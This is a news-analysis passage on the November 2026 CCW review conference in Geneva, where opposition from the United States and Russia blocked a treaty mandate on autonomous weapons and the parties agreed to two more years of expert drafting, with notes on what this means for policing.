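The CCW's parties began their five-yearly review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, 76 states wanted negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, more than half its membership. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol.

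Decisions required consensus, so the majority could not decide alone. The legal news service JURIST reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL governs the weapons. In September, Russia had told the other parties that each state should decide its own form of human control.

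On 21 November, a day later than planned, the parties agreed on a compromise that gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether the instrument will be binding only after the group has finished drafting it. Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots complained that the decision would delay a ban on systems that target people.

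Both reactions are fair. The previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, and the new one covers the instrument itself. But the governments that weakened the September report can use the same veto on any line of the next draft, and the United States and Russia have given no sign that they will accept a binding text in 2028.

The compromise changes little for policing. The September elements, the obvious starting point for the new draft, are tied to the CCW's scope and to the law of armed conflict. They are not final, because the group recommended them "without prejudice" to later discussions, and Switzerland has asked that important points missing from them stay under consideration. A government that wants police machines covered could propose this at the group's next sessions, in March and August 2027, but would have to persuade the other 127 parties not to object.
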